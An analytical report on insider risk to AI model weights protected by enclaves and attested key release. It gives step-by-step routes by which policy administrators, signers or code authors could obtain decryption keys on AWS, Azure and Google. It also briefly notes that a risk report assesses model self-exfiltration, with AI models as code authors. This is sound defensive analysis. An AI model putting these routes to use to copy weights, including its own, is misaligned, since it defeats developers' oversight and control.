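# Insider risk from the people who write, build and authorise code that can decrypt AI model weights

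## Who can still reach the weights once they decrypt only inside attested code?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, up to a few trillion of them in the largest models. They result from the developer's spending on computing power, data and research, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's restrictions or monitoring. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, a thief would then need only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). RAND also counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

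Insider risk comes from people to whom the developer has given access. An employee may take the weights for money or out of conviction, act under threat, or lose control of a laptop to someone else. The usual remedies are background checks, logging and shorter access lists. Confidential computing is more drastic. It uses special hardware to make the weights readable only inside a program whose identity a remote system has checked, so most employees cannot read them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much else, but they agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next step for weight security, although RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

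Insiders who write the program that decrypts the weights, build it, or approve it in the key system can still reach the weights after other insiders have lost access.

### The ordinary case

A server can encrypt weights on disk and on the network, but it has to hold them unencrypted in memory to compute with them. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read that memory. An administrator can therefore take the weights without a sophisticated exploit, by copying the weight file with the inference service's credentials, attaching a debugger or dumping the machine's memory.

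Researchers often have the same access by design. RAND says that many workflows, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model), give their users full access to the weights. RAND considers copying trivial for anyone with direct read access. Frontier models run to terabytes, which makes them somewhat harder to steal, but a thief can shrink the file to four bits per weight and still have a model that performs decently.

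### What an enclave adds

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a process or virtual machine isolated by hardware. The host's operating system and administrators cannot read its memory, and the hardware switches off the debugging features that would let an outsider watch the program run. Intel, AMD and Amazon Web Services sell versions, and some of NVIDIA's AI chips have a matching mode.

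Isolation is of little use to a developer who doesn't know what is running inside the enclave. So at launch the hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings loaded into the enclave. Changing even one byte of the code changes the measurement. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of the measurement, and a remote party checks that statement before trusting the enclave. Attested code is the code that runs inside the enclave and is covered by the measurement.

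The most important remote party here is the key management service (KMS), which holds the key to the encrypted weights. Its key release policy determines which attested code may receive or use that key. The policy contains one or more reference values, each of which is either an exact measurement or the identity of a signer. The choice affects insider risk because a policy that names a signer admits every program that signer approves. A policy administrator is anyone who can change the policy or change who has permission to do so.

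### One key release, step by step

The sequence below follows *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a whitepaper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. W stands for the weights, D for the data key that encrypts them, and Enc(k, x) for x encrypted under key k.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts Enc(D, W) in ordinary cloud storage. The KMS holds D. (More often the KMS holds a second key that unwraps an encrypted copy of D, an arrangement known as envelope encryption. The logic stays the same.)
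2. A loader program on the host starts the enclave, and the hardware records its measurement, m. The enclave copies in the encrypted weights, which it cannot yet read.
3. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys, a public key p and a private key s. The private key never leaves the enclave's memory.
4. The enclave obtains an attestation document that contains both m and p under the hardware's signature, and sends it to the KMS through the host.
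5. The KMS verifies the signature and compares m with the reference values in its policy. If nothing matches, the exchange ends there.
6. If m matches, the KMS sends back Enc(p, D). The enclave recovers D with its private key s, and then W with D.

The host relays every message between the enclave and the KMS, and the scheme assumes that an attacker may control the host. If the temporary public key p travelled separately from the attestation, a dishonest administrator could replace it with their own public key and read the reply. The hardware prevents this by signing the measurement m and p together, so changing either one invalidates the signature. An eavesdropper who records the whole exchange learns nothing useful without the private key s.

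Once the weights decrypt only inside attested code, any code that the policy accepts can decrypt them. An insider therefore needs some influence over that code or the policy, and doesn't need to know the key D.

### Attestation identifies code without vouching for it

An engineer could add a line to the enclave's program that hides the decrypted weights, a few bytes at a time, in the replies it sends out. The hardware will accurately measure the altered program and sign the measurement. If that measurement enters the policy through the same routine as every legitimate update, the KMS will release the key, and the program will leak the weights even though every step of the protocol has worked as designed.

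The enclave's program must be able to decrypt the weights and communicate with the outside to answer users, so it could also leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore require that the program do nothing with the weights beyond what inference (running the model to produce answers) strictly needs. The hardware does not enforce this requirement, so meeting it depends on the people who write the code. A leak is not always as obvious as a line that copies a file. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight by its index, which an insider can call repeatedly until they have the full set.

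NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its documentation for running proprietary models on customers' premises, lists threats that confidential computing does not protect against. These include a malicious image supplied by the model provider, vulnerable inference code inside the enclave, a compromised administrator of attestation or key release, physical attacks, and side channels, which reveal secrets through traces such as timing. The document also lists attacks from outside the enclave that the technology does stop, such as a host administrator trying to read memory or an intruder copying files off a disk.

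An exfiltration path is any route by which the weights, or the key that decrypts them, leave the enclave for someone not authorised to hold them. Confidential computing closes the paths that run through the host. The developer's own procedures determine how open the paths through the code and the policy remain.

### The reference design of June 2025

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide a confidential inference system into three components, and each gives insiders a different kind of opening.

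The confidential inference service runs in production. Each host runs an enclave program that decrypts and invokes the model, along with ordinary programs that start the enclave and carry its traffic through one predefined tunnel. The enclave program contains no secrets and nothing specific to any one model, so the same loader can serve many models and, if well designed, may rarely need to change. This is probably the design's most useful property for reducing insider risk, since each change is a chance to slip in malicious code. The AI chips complicate the design because they, rather than the central processor, do the heavy arithmetic. Some chips can attest to their own state and receive encrypted data. Designers have to attach other chips to a processor's enclave, and the weights then cross the connection between the two unencrypted.

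Model provisioning is the procedure that encrypts the weights and sets up the KMS. The whitepaper acknowledges that it covers only inference. If training and fine-tuning happen outside an enclave, plaintext weights exist before provisioning, and whoever ran the training could have kept a copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two remedies but don't work out the details. A developer can harden the training servers and destroy the plaintext once provisioning is complete, or train inside an enclave from the start. Provisioning also determines who may edit the key release policy, and the whitepaper states that anyone who may do so can technically decrypt the weights.

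The development and build environment turns source code into an enclave image and records its measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call it an "extremely fruitful target" for attackers, because malicious code planted there ends up in the one place where the weights are readable. They want every interested party to be able to audit the source code, and they want proof that the finished binary matches that source, because the build could add code that the audit didn't cover.

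### What RAND requires of an enclave

RAND grades weight security on five levels. A developer at Security Level 4 (SL4) can probably thwart most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, while SL5 is meant to counter the top-priority operations of the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND calls for enclaves at both levels to be protected against physical attack, to generate and store the weight encryption key themselves, and to run code that is fixed in advance, audited and signed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 and SL5 in effect require the KMS to run inside the enclave.

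RAND's text for SL4 states the three conditions almost word for word, though it says confidential computing applies "when available". The passage does not mention a KMS, but it requires the key to originate in the enclave and stay only there, so the whitepaper's conclusion is a fair reading. It is also an informed one, because Dan Lahav, chief executive of Pattern Labs (now Irregular), co-wrote the RAND report. The key release described above does not meet RAND's condition for SL4, because a KMS outside the enclave holds D. That arrangement is more convenient, though, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain why developers may prefer it. Some kinds of enclave have no persistent storage, so a KMS inside one may have to run continuously or lose its keys. Moving the KMS inside an enclave transfers the policy administrator's power to whoever writes and signs that enclave's code.

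The whitepaper treats SL4 and SL5 together, which obscures how much they differ on insider risk. At SL4, the assurance that no weights will leave depends on the audited code. At SL5, RAND calls for one of two stricter arrangements. A developer may keep the weights on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes of data of any kind may leave each month. Otherwise, it must keep them in purpose-built devices modelled on hardware security modules, the sealed boxes in which banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys. The weights themselves, not only their key, would exist solely inside the device's enclave, which would support only inference and limited fine-tuning. These limits must be "enforced at the hardware level, not only through the validation of signed code", so an engineer with the power to sign new code still could not make the device release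 the weights.

RAND knew of no working example of such a device. In 2024 it also noted that confidential computing on GPUs lacked the protection against physical attack that SL4 demands, so the hardware could not yet meet the condition when RAND published it. The enclaves that developers can buy keep weights secret only as long as the attested code does not release them. The people who write and approve that code therefore remain in the trusted computing base (TCB), which comprises all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the weights to stay secret, together with the people who can change it.

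### The roles that remain

Seven roles keep some power over the weights after isolation. The table gives the one thing that each can change.

| Role | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Author | The source code of the program that runs inside the enclave |
| Reviewer | Whether a proposed change enters the accepted source |
| Build administrator | The binary that comes out of a given source |
| Signer | Which binaries carry the signature that verifiers accept |
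| Policy administrator | Which measurements or signers the KMS accepts |
| Cloud provider | The hypervisor and other platform software under the enclave, often including the KMS |
| Chip vendor | The hardware and firmware that isolate memory and sign attestations |

In a small team, one engineer may hold three or four of these powers. An author normally needs a careless or complicit reviewer, whereas a policy administrator acting alone may not need to change the code at all. An author may also be an AI model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on catastrophic risks from its own models describes heavy internal use of Claude Opus 4.6 for coding. One of the pathways to harm it assesses is self-exfiltration, in which a model gets its own weights out.

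Cohere's *Security Model* describes Model Vault Encrypted, the AI developer's commercial enclave service. It lists what a customer must trust, including the processor and GPU firmware, Intel's attestation service, the pipeline that builds the virtual machine image and registers its measurements, and the container images and policy. It lists Cohere itself as "not trusted". That claim relies on the pipeline being open source and auditable by anyone, so it depends on somebody actually auditing it. Some low-level firmware from the hardware and cloud vendors is closed, so the customer can confirm that it is genuine but cannot inspect it.

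The later calculations use a hypothetical laboratory where 300 engineers, researchers and administrators could read the best model's weights in plain form before isolation. The laboratory then provisions the weights for enclaves, destroys every plaintext copy and moves its research onto restricted interfaces. Afterwards, 15 employees hold one of the first five roles in the table. The laboratory does not know how many staff at the cloud provider and the chip vendor to add to that number.

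The figures come without evidence, but they are not unreasonable compared with RAND's. For SL3, the security level just below those that call for enclaves, RAND would let at most 100 people run arbitrary code on the weights through an interface with capped output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some experts told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to "the low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. On paper, isolation brings the laboratory down to the low tens. But headcount alone can't show whether 15 people with these particular powers are a smaller risk than 300 with ordinary read access.

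### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published the most about using enclaves to protect weights, all of it research. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the whitepaper in June 2025, the company said it was working on a system of this kind but was "still early in this work" and could not forecast what would come of it. The design puts a small trusted loader on a separate virtual machine. Most of the inference software stays outside, where engineers can change it often without touching the weights. The loader runs only programs signed by a continuous integration server (the machine that automatically builds and tests new code), and that server is supposed to sign only what several engineers have reviewed. A keyserver checks the attestation and releases the keys. This design places the build administrator's power and the signer's in the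 same machine, the continuous integration server.

The post also acknowledges that Anthropic would for now rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building, because encrypted memory could not yet be shared easily with AI chips. That arrangement falls short of a full enclave as defined earlier. Using several kinds of chip makes a complete solution even harder, because an enclave on one does not protect a plaintext copy of the weights on another. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1, lists Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs among the hardware on which Anthropic trains and runs its models, each with its own security architecture.

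Google has gone furthest with a product. In April 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced that customers would be able to run Gemini models in their own data centres, on NVIDIA Blackwell systems with confidential computing. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called it the first proprietary frontier model offered for on-premises use, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had nothing comparable at the time. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the release that August, with confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs. How far it has spread is less clear. In April 2026 NVIDIA still described the Blackwell version as "in preview", while *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* (LaPan, 2026), a vendor announcement from the same month, said Gemini was available on customers' premises through the hosting company Cirrascale.

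NVIDIA has also published a general design for other frontier developers who want to sell this way, in which the customer receives encrypted weights and the key is released after attestation. The design is not evidence that any particular developer has adopted it. In both cases, the enclave protects the weights from an outsider, the customer. The model provider still supplies the code and sets the release policy, so its own code authors, signers and administrators keep all the power they had.

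Other systems protect users' data rather than the weights. Cohere lists a privileged insider at the company among the threats its service should withstand, but the service keeps only prompts and responses from that insider. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes the extension of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests from Apple devices, to Google's data centres with Intel and NVIDIA enclaves. Its stated purpose is also user privacy. These products are good evidence that attested inference works commercially, but weak evidence about weight theft by employees, because they are not designed to prevent it.

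It is hard to find public evidence that a frontier developer has used enclaves to prevent its own staff from accessing its weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists ten notable controls on model weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that a second employee must approve each request for access. The list does not include enclaves, but Anthropic redacted parts of the report, so the omission is only weak evidence that it doesn't use them. It is more informative that Anthropic does not claim its protections stop "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people with persistent access to systems that process model weights, or with the ability to request temporary access. That definition would cover all 300 people at the invented laboratory, but it might not cover an engineer who writes the loader and never logs in to a server.

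## What can someone who edits the key release policy do?

Someone who can edit the key release policy can make the KMS release the data key to their own program, or to an ordinary computer with no enclave. Code review, reproducible builds and signatures don't prevent this, because they protect the program the developer meant to run, and the person editing the policy doesn't need to change that program.

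### One edit, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over an administrator's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS). A dishonest administrator could use their own account to do what this attacker does. Suppose the developer encrypts the weights, W, with a data key, D, and keeps the result, Enc(D, W), in AWS's storage service. AWS KMS holds a second key, K, which encrypts D. The policy on K allows decryption only for requests from an enclave with the right measurement.

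1. The attacker searches the account, finds Enc(D, W) and sees that K protects D.
2. They add a statement to K's policy that lets their own user decrypt with K and sets no condition about enclaves.
3. From an ordinary computer, they send the encrypted copy of D to the KMS and ask for its decryption. The KMS returns D.
4. They decrypt the weights with D and remove the statement they added.

The example is hypothetical, but AWS's documentation supports it. When a request includes an attestation document, AWS encrypts the reply with the enclave's public key. If the caller's permission doesn't require an attestation document, the caller can leave it out and get the reply in plaintext.

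The attack works because a policy is a list of alternatives. AWS allows a request if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. With a₁ to aₙ for the permissions and f for a prohibition that applies to the request:

access = (a₁ or a₂ or … or aₙ) and not f

Checks on the enclave's code make one of these permissions very strict, but someone who can edit the policy can bypass it by adding another permission that their own request always satisfies.

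An insider who has already copied the encrypted weights would need the altered policy only for as long as one request takes. The encrypted weights sit in ordinary storage, so an insider could copy them months ahead. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker may steal them and wait for a chance to decrypt them. A data key is usually 32 bytes long, so limits on outgoing bandwidth won't stop it from leaving, but they still help if they cover the encrypted weights as well as the plaintext ones.

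*A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, warns that connecting an enclave to an external key service such as AWS KMS adds new threats, even when the same provider runs both, and that operational risks remain when the cryptography is correct. Editing the key release policy is one such operational risk, because every cryptographic step still works as intended.

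### Who can change the rule on AWS

In AWS, nobody has access to a key, including the account's root user (the login that owns the whole account), until a policy or grant provides it. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, a developer who creates a key from a program without writing a policy gets one that gives the owning account full access. This default policy also lets the account's administrators give access through IAM, AWS's general system of identities and permissions. An IAM administrator can then give themselves the right to decrypt without editing the key's own policy.

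Keys created in AWS's web console can also have "key administrators", who manage the key but have no permission to decrypt with it. However, AWS warns that they can change the key's policy and create grants, so they can give themselves any permission they lack. The default policy statement for key administrators also uses wildcards, so when AWS adds a new operation whose name begins with a listed verb, they automatically get permission to use it.

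Developers can tighten these defaults. AWS suggests excluding decryption from the account's blanket permission, but an administrator who can still edit the policy can add it back, so this adds one step to the attack. Another configuration from AWS stops IAM policies from granting access to the key, but the root user keeps full control.

Grants are easier to overlook. A grant is a permission attached to a key separately from its policy. AWS's *Creating grants* explains that grants have "constraints" instead of a policy's conditions, and that there are only two types. One concerns the labels sent with the request (the encryption context), and the other concerns the AWS resource behind it. Neither can require an enclave's measurement. A grant can therefore let someone decrypt D from a laptop while the key's policy still contains its strict rule about enclaves, and an auditor who reads only the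 policy will miss it. AWS also notes that someone whose right to create grants comes from a policy doesn't need to hold the permission they are granting.

AWS's *Controlling access to grants* (2025) lists conditions that a developer can place on the right to create grants. AWS also lets a policy limit who may receive a grant and for which operations. A prohibition should be stronger because it overrides any permission, so if the policy forbids decryption for every request without the right measurement, a grant should not get round it. But a policy administrator can delete the prohibition.

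Re-encryption, in which the KMS decrypts something internally and encrypts it again under a different key, is another gap. According to AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, conditions about an enclave's measurement apply to five operations, including decryption and the generation of new data keys, but not to re-encryption. An insider with re-encryption rights on K could re-encrypt D under a key they control and then decrypt it. The console's default statement for ordinary key users grants both decryption and re-encryption without any enclave condition, so a developer who restricts only decryption still lets those users re-encrypt D.

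In some set-ups, a few other powers can have the same effect as editing the key release policy. Some policies grant access based on a key's tags or aliases, so anyone who can change those can change who has access. If K is a multi-region key, an administrator may be able to copy it to another AWS region, which also requires the right to set a key policy. If the developer imported K instead of letting AWS generate it, whoever generated it outside the KMS could have kept a copy.

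AWS does produce useful evidence. CloudTrail, its log of calls to AWS services, records the attested measurements with each request that an enclave makes to the KMS. A decryption without any measurement would stand out if the developer expected only enclaves to use K. Changing a policy is also a call to the KMS, so it should leave an entry too. Somebody has to read the log, though, and by then the attacker may have D. Changing K afterwards won't make a stolen copy of the weights unreadable. (Whether a public log could deter such edits is a separate matter, which comes later.)

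### A rule that names a hash and a rule that names a signer

AWS enclaves report several measurements, called platform configuration registers (PCRs). AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* defines PCR0 as a hash of the enclave image and PCR8 as a measure of the certificate that signed the image. A rule that names PCR0 accepts only one exact build, while a rule that names PCR8 accepts every image signed with that certificate, including any built later.

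Suppose the hypothetical laboratory releases a new enclave program every two weeks. Of its 15 remaining insiders, four are policy administrators and two others hold the signing key.

Under the PCR0 rule, each release needs two policy edits. *Enclave Operations*, the guide to a small AWS enclave project called Containment Chamber, describes them: each key holder adds the new hash beside the old one before someone deploys the new image, then removes the old hash once every server has changed over. At 26 releases a year, that is 52 edits, or one a week. Each new hash is 96 hexadecimal digits long, and nobody can tell by sight whether it belongs to reviewed code. Containment Chamber's key holders are supposed to rebuild the image and compare hashes before adding the new one. If the laboratory's administrators skip that step, they copy in whatever hash the build team sends. A malicious edit would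 also be hard to notice among so many legitimate ones.

Under the PCR8 rule, a normal release needs no policy edit. Edits become rare, so the laboratory can raise an alarm on any edit. But either holder of the signing key can now sign a program that nobody has reviewed, and the KMS will accept it under the existing policy. The policy still needs an occasional edit, because AWS's tools will not start an image whose signing certificate has expired, and a replacement certificate would normally have a different PCR8 value.

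AWS also publishes a sample policy that requires PCR0, PCR8 and several other measurements. The table compares the three arrangements for an insider who can run a program under an AWS role that the policy accepts.

| Insider acting alone | Rule names the hash | Rule names the signer | Rule requires both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy administrator | Can obtain the key | Can obtain the key | Can obtain the key |
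| Holder of the signing key | Needs a policy edit | Can obtain the key | Needs a policy edit |
| Author whose leak has passed review | Needs a policy edit | Needs a signature | Needs both |

Policy administrators can obtain the key in all three cases because they can delete whichever condition the policy contains. They therefore keep this power when the policy names a signer. Naming a signer gives the signers a similar power and relieves the administrators of routine work. In the laboratory, it raises the number of people who could act alone from four to six.

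The hash rule is better on this count, provided that somebody rebuilds each release before approving its hash. Without that check, approval would become a weekly formality, the laboratory would lose the benefit of noticing unusual edits, and I would not expect the hash to add much.

AWS recommends using PCR8 together with PCR3 "for the best flexibility", which is advice about convenience. PCR3 is a hash of the AWS role assigned to the machine that hosts the enclave. It stops a signed program from obtaining the key on a machine with the wrong role, but it won't stop an administrator who can assign the right role.

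CloudTrail makes the signer rule somewhat safer because it records the image hash, even though the rule doesn't name the hash. The developer can compare the logged hashes with its list of software releases and find a signed program that nobody announced, but only after the key has been released.

### Azure and Google

Microsoft's Azure Key Vault can release a key to an enclave, a feature Microsoft calls secure key release. AWS KMS examines an enclave's attestation document itself, whereas Azure uses a separate attestation service that checks the hardware's report and issues a signed token. The token contains claims, such as the processor type or the virtual machine's measurement. The key's release policy lists the accepted attestation services, called authorities, and the claims required from each. Key Vault can release the key if the token meets the requirements for any one authority.

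Microsoft's example policy requires the machine to run on a genuine AMD processor with the SEV-SNP isolation technology and to count as a compliant Azure confidential virtual machine. Neither requirement identifies the software inside. A separate permission limits release to one virtual machine's identity, but anyone who controls the software on that machine could put a leaking program there, and the release policy would still accept it. The token in the same example contains a launch measurement, and a stricter policy could require a specific value for it. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* also shows a rule that checks an enclave's signer, with the same trade-off as PCR8. The first version of the grammar supports only equality tests, so a developer who wants to accept several exact measurements has to list each one.

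An insider who could add their own attestation authority to the policy would not need an enclave, because their server could sign a token with any claims they liked. Microsoft's documentation from 2024 is inconsistent on whether Azure permits this. The page on policy grammar says that another attestation server may work if it meets technical requirements that include a certificate tracing back to the company DigiCert. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* says that Key Vault accepts only Microsoft's own attestation service. However, customers can run a private instance of that service, and a developer who does so should count its administrators as potential insider risks.

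Release policies on Azure are mutable by default. According to Microsoft's *az keyvault key*, the reference for its command-line tool, anyone with the "update" permission on keys can replace the policy. The same permission lets them change which operations the key allows, which can matter more. The key in Microsoft's worked example permits ordinary decryption as well as release, so someone with the separate "decrypt" permission could submit the encrypted copy of D and get D back. The release policy would not prevent this because it governs only release. A developer who wants attestation to control access to D has to remove decryption and unwrapping from the permitted operations and control who can put them back.

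Other Azure permissions are weaker but still worth watching:

- Someone who may create keys can reuse an existing name, which produces a new version of the key. The new version can't decrypt old material. If the developer's provisioning tool always uses the latest version, though, the next model could end up under a policy that the insider wrote.
- A key backup is useless outside Azure's service, and Azure restores it only within the same subscription and geographical area. An insider who controls another vault there might restore the key and then use the permissions they hold in that vault.
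- In Managed HSM, Azure's service of dedicated hardware security modules, Microsoft separates administrators from the people who use keys. The administrators manage role assignments, however, so an administrator may be able to assign themselves the role they lack.

When Azure releases a key, its reply includes the policy in force and the times when the key was created and last updated. The developer's enclave program could check these and raise an alarm after an unexpected change. An attacker's program would ignore them, so this check cannot replace a record kept by somebody else.

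Google's equivalent for virtual machines is Confidential Space. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe its build procedure as creating a container image and then signing its measurements, which suits rules based on who signed them. Google keeps the attestation condition in its identity system, separate from the key's list of permitted users. A developer has to protect both, because an insider could loosen the condition or add an ordinary account to the list.

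### Moving the KMS

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options for the KMS: the cloud provider's own service, a server that belongs to the developer, and a program inside an enclave.

The cloud service is the most convenient option. AWS, for instance, can already check attestation from its own enclaves. A well-built service also never reveals K, even to the customer, and allows only a short list of operations with it. But the developer has to trust its cloud account and the provider, whose staff could in principle bypass the policy.

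According to the whitepaper, a developer's own server "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor". This is true only of edits made through the cloud account, because someone still has to install the server, write its configuration and update its software. Trustee, for example, an open-source key broker that developers can run themselves, checks attestation and releases secrets under a policy, but its operator supplies the policy and the reference values. Anyone who can change that configuration is in effect a policy administrator. The whitepaper's warning about people who may edit the policy has no exception for private servers.

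A private server could even make an insider's work easier. Unless K is stored in a hardware security module, an administrator with full control of the server may be able to read K from memory without editing the policy, so an alarm on policy edits would not go off. The people who write the server's software gain power too, because they could deliberately leave a mistake in the code that checks attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that this check is difficult to get right, and a KMS that verifies the signature wrongly could accept a malicious enclave in place of the real one.

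A KMS on a private server can be kept separate from the AWS account that holds the encrypted weights. An attacker who takes over the account then gets the encrypted weights but has to break into a second system to reach the KMS. This is a substantial improvement if the two systems have different administrators. If the same small infrastructure team runs both, or if the private server runs in the same AWS account, the developer has taken on a hard engineering task for little protection against its own staff.

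The third placement puts the KMS inside an enclave, which generates K and never lets it out. Administrators of the host and the cloud account can no longer read K or edit the rule from outside. The KMS program itself still needs a way to decide which inference programs may use K. There are two broad designs:

1. The authors write the accepted measurements into the KMS program. Changing the rule then means changing the program, which gives the KMS a new measurement of its own. The old KMS enclave must pass K to the new one, so it needs a rule for recognising its successor.
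2. The KMS program accepts an updated rule from outside if the update has the right signature. Whoever holds that signing key is then the policy administrator.

The same question comes up if the developer runs several copies of the KMS so that one crash doesn't destroy K, because an existing copy has to decide whether to share K with a new one.

With the first design, the enclave does have one considerable advantage, because nobody can change the rule through a web console in a few seconds. They have to change code, and the developer can apply every check it uses for the inference program to the KMS as well. A developer with weak code review and a weak build process gains less, since the security of the whole arrangement then depends on that review and build process.

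### Policies that nobody can change

The developer could forbid edits to the policy altogether. Azure lets someone flag a release policy as immutable, after which nobody can change it. According to Microsoft's description, the flag freezes only the release policy, so the developer still has to control the list of permitted operations.

When a developer creates a key, AWS checks that they will still be able to change its policy. The developer can bypass that check and write a policy that gives nobody the right to edit it. But AWS also tells customers to contact its support staff if they lose control of a key, for example by deleting the only user with access. A developer therefore can't assume that a locked policy will stay locked. An insider might try to persuade the support staff that a deliberate lock was an accident.

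The main argument against immutable policies is that software needs repairs. Suppose the policy on K accepts one exact measurement, and an engineer finds a flaw in the enclave program. The corrected program has a different measurement, so K's policy will never accept it. The developer has to create a new key with a new policy and transfer D to it, but only the flawed program can obtain D.

The developer could have prepared for this by building a transfer function into the original program. That function needs a rule about which successor to trust, and the rule gives somebody the power that immutability was supposed to remove. The developer could instead keep a recovery copy of D or of the weights somewhere else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an insecure backup can defeat the scheme. The people who guard the backup also become insiders with access to the weights. Without either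 precaution, the flaw could force the developer to choose between running a program it knows is unsafe and losing a model that was very expensive to train.

An immutable policy that names a signer avoids this problem. The developer can keep signing repaired versions, and policy administrators can't redirect the release of the key. But the holders of the signing key keep their power permanently. If someone steals that key, the developer can't remove it from the policy and has to disable K and move everything to a new key. The policy will also keep accepting old signed versions with known flaws unless it has a rule about versions, which a later section covers.

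On balance, freezing the policy makes most sense when the policy names a signer and no single person can sign alone. Freezing then removes the risk from administrators who could otherwise edit the policy. Freezing a policy that names an exact hash suits a short-lived deployment, such as a model on a customer's premises that will get a new key with its next release, but is a poor fit for a service that engineers patch every two weeks.

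### Keeping the KMS offline

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest that the developer keep the KMS offline by default and connect it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. An enclave needs D when it loads the model and doesn't need it again for each user's question, so the KMS could stay disconnected for long periods. A policy edit during those periods would have no effect until someone reconnected the KMS, and a decryption request at an unexpected time would fail.

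How much this helps depends on who reconnects it. A customer can't disconnect AWS KMS but can disable the key. By default, key administrators on AWS can both enable the key and change its policy, so a dishonest administrator could quickly do both. On Azure, the "update" permission also covers both the policy and the setting that enables the key. An expiry date won't disable a key on Azure's Managed HSM, which allows expired keys to be released and used for decryption. The developer has to disable the key explicitly and reserve the power to re-enable it for someone who can't edit the policy.

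Physical disconnection is stronger, and it is one of the better reasons for running a private KMS. An altered policy would have no effect until someone reconnected the KMS, either at the machine or through a separate control system. Disconnection also slows recovery. If a server crashes at night, its replacement can't load the model until someone brings the KMS back. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow for automatic reconnection, which avoids that delay but adds another control system with its own administrators. In a large public service that adds and restarts servers all day, the KMS would rarely be offline. Disconnection is more practical for a dangerous model that a few approved users run on a fixed set of machines.

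A developer can also limit how much one bad edit exposes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend against protecting too many copies of a model with the same KMS key. Using separate keys for separate models would also help, provided that different people administer them. If the same four administrators control every policy, any one of them can repeat the edit for each key.

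## Can code review find a deliberate leak in an AI inference stack?

A policy administrator can get the key without touching the enclave's program, while a programmer can put a leak in the program without changing the policy that accepts it. Code review is the main defence against such a leak, and it can work well on a few thousand lines that rarely change, provided the reviewers are looking for sabotage. But the software that serves a large model has millions of lines, some of which change every day, and there is no good evidence that reviewers could reliably find one hidden leak in it.

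### What sits inside the boundary

A large model needs a processor and usually several GPUs, so the enclave has to cover both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how current hardware does this. Intel's TDX technology encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine, NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPUs, and the hardware encrypts the links between them. The remote party checks one signed report on the virtual machine and another on the GPU.

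Protecting a whole virtual machine is convenient because existing software can run in it almost unchanged, but it makes the TCB very large. As *OTRO* (2026), a paper on hiding a confidential model's memory accesses, points out, the guest operating system and all its applications run inside the protected boundary. A typical stack contains these parts:

| Part | What it does | Who can read the source |
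|---|---|---|
| Guest firmware | Starts the virtual machine | Anyone, for common open-source versions |
| Linux kernel | Manages memory, devices and networking | Anyone |
| GPU driver | Gives programs access to the GPU | Anyone for the open kernel modules; NVIDIA for the rest |
| CUDA libraries | Do the arithmetic on the GPU | Mostly NVIDIA alone |
| PyTorch | Turns the model's layers into GPU operations | Anyone |
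| Serving engine | Groups users' requests and runs the model | Anyone for vLLM; the developer alone for an in-house engine |
| Container runtime | Starts the other programs | Anyone, for common versions |
| Attestation client | Asks for the signed measurement and the key | Depends on the developer |

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its open kernel modules with every driver release. When it first did this, *NVIDIA Surprises with Open Source GPU Kernel Modules* reported that the driver's components outside the kernel would remain proprietary.

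Linux has the best public line count. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* (sk, June 2026) reports results from four counting tools run on the same copy of version 7.2-rc1. A plain count of every line in every file gave 43.2 million. Two tools that recognise programming languages and leave out comments and blank lines gave about 32.4 million lines of code. A third gave 30.5 million because by default it skips a type of file that describes hardware. Equally careful current counts for PyTorch, vLLM or the container runtime are hard to find, and outsiders can't count the source lines of NVIDIA's closed libraries.

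*Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Cohen, 2006), which draws on a large study of reviews at Cisco, advises reviewers to read fewer than about 500 lines an hour. At that speed, one person would need 64,800 hours to read the Linux kernel once, or 36 years at 1,800 working hours a year.

That figure overstates the task, because an enclave doesn't need the whole kernel. Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of the source is drivers. AMD's graphics driver alone, which a server with NVIDIA GPUs doesn't need, has about 6.35 million lines. Even if a developer could remove 95 per cent of the kernel, one reader would need nearly two years to read the remaining 1.6 million lines, and several new versions of Linux would come out in that time.

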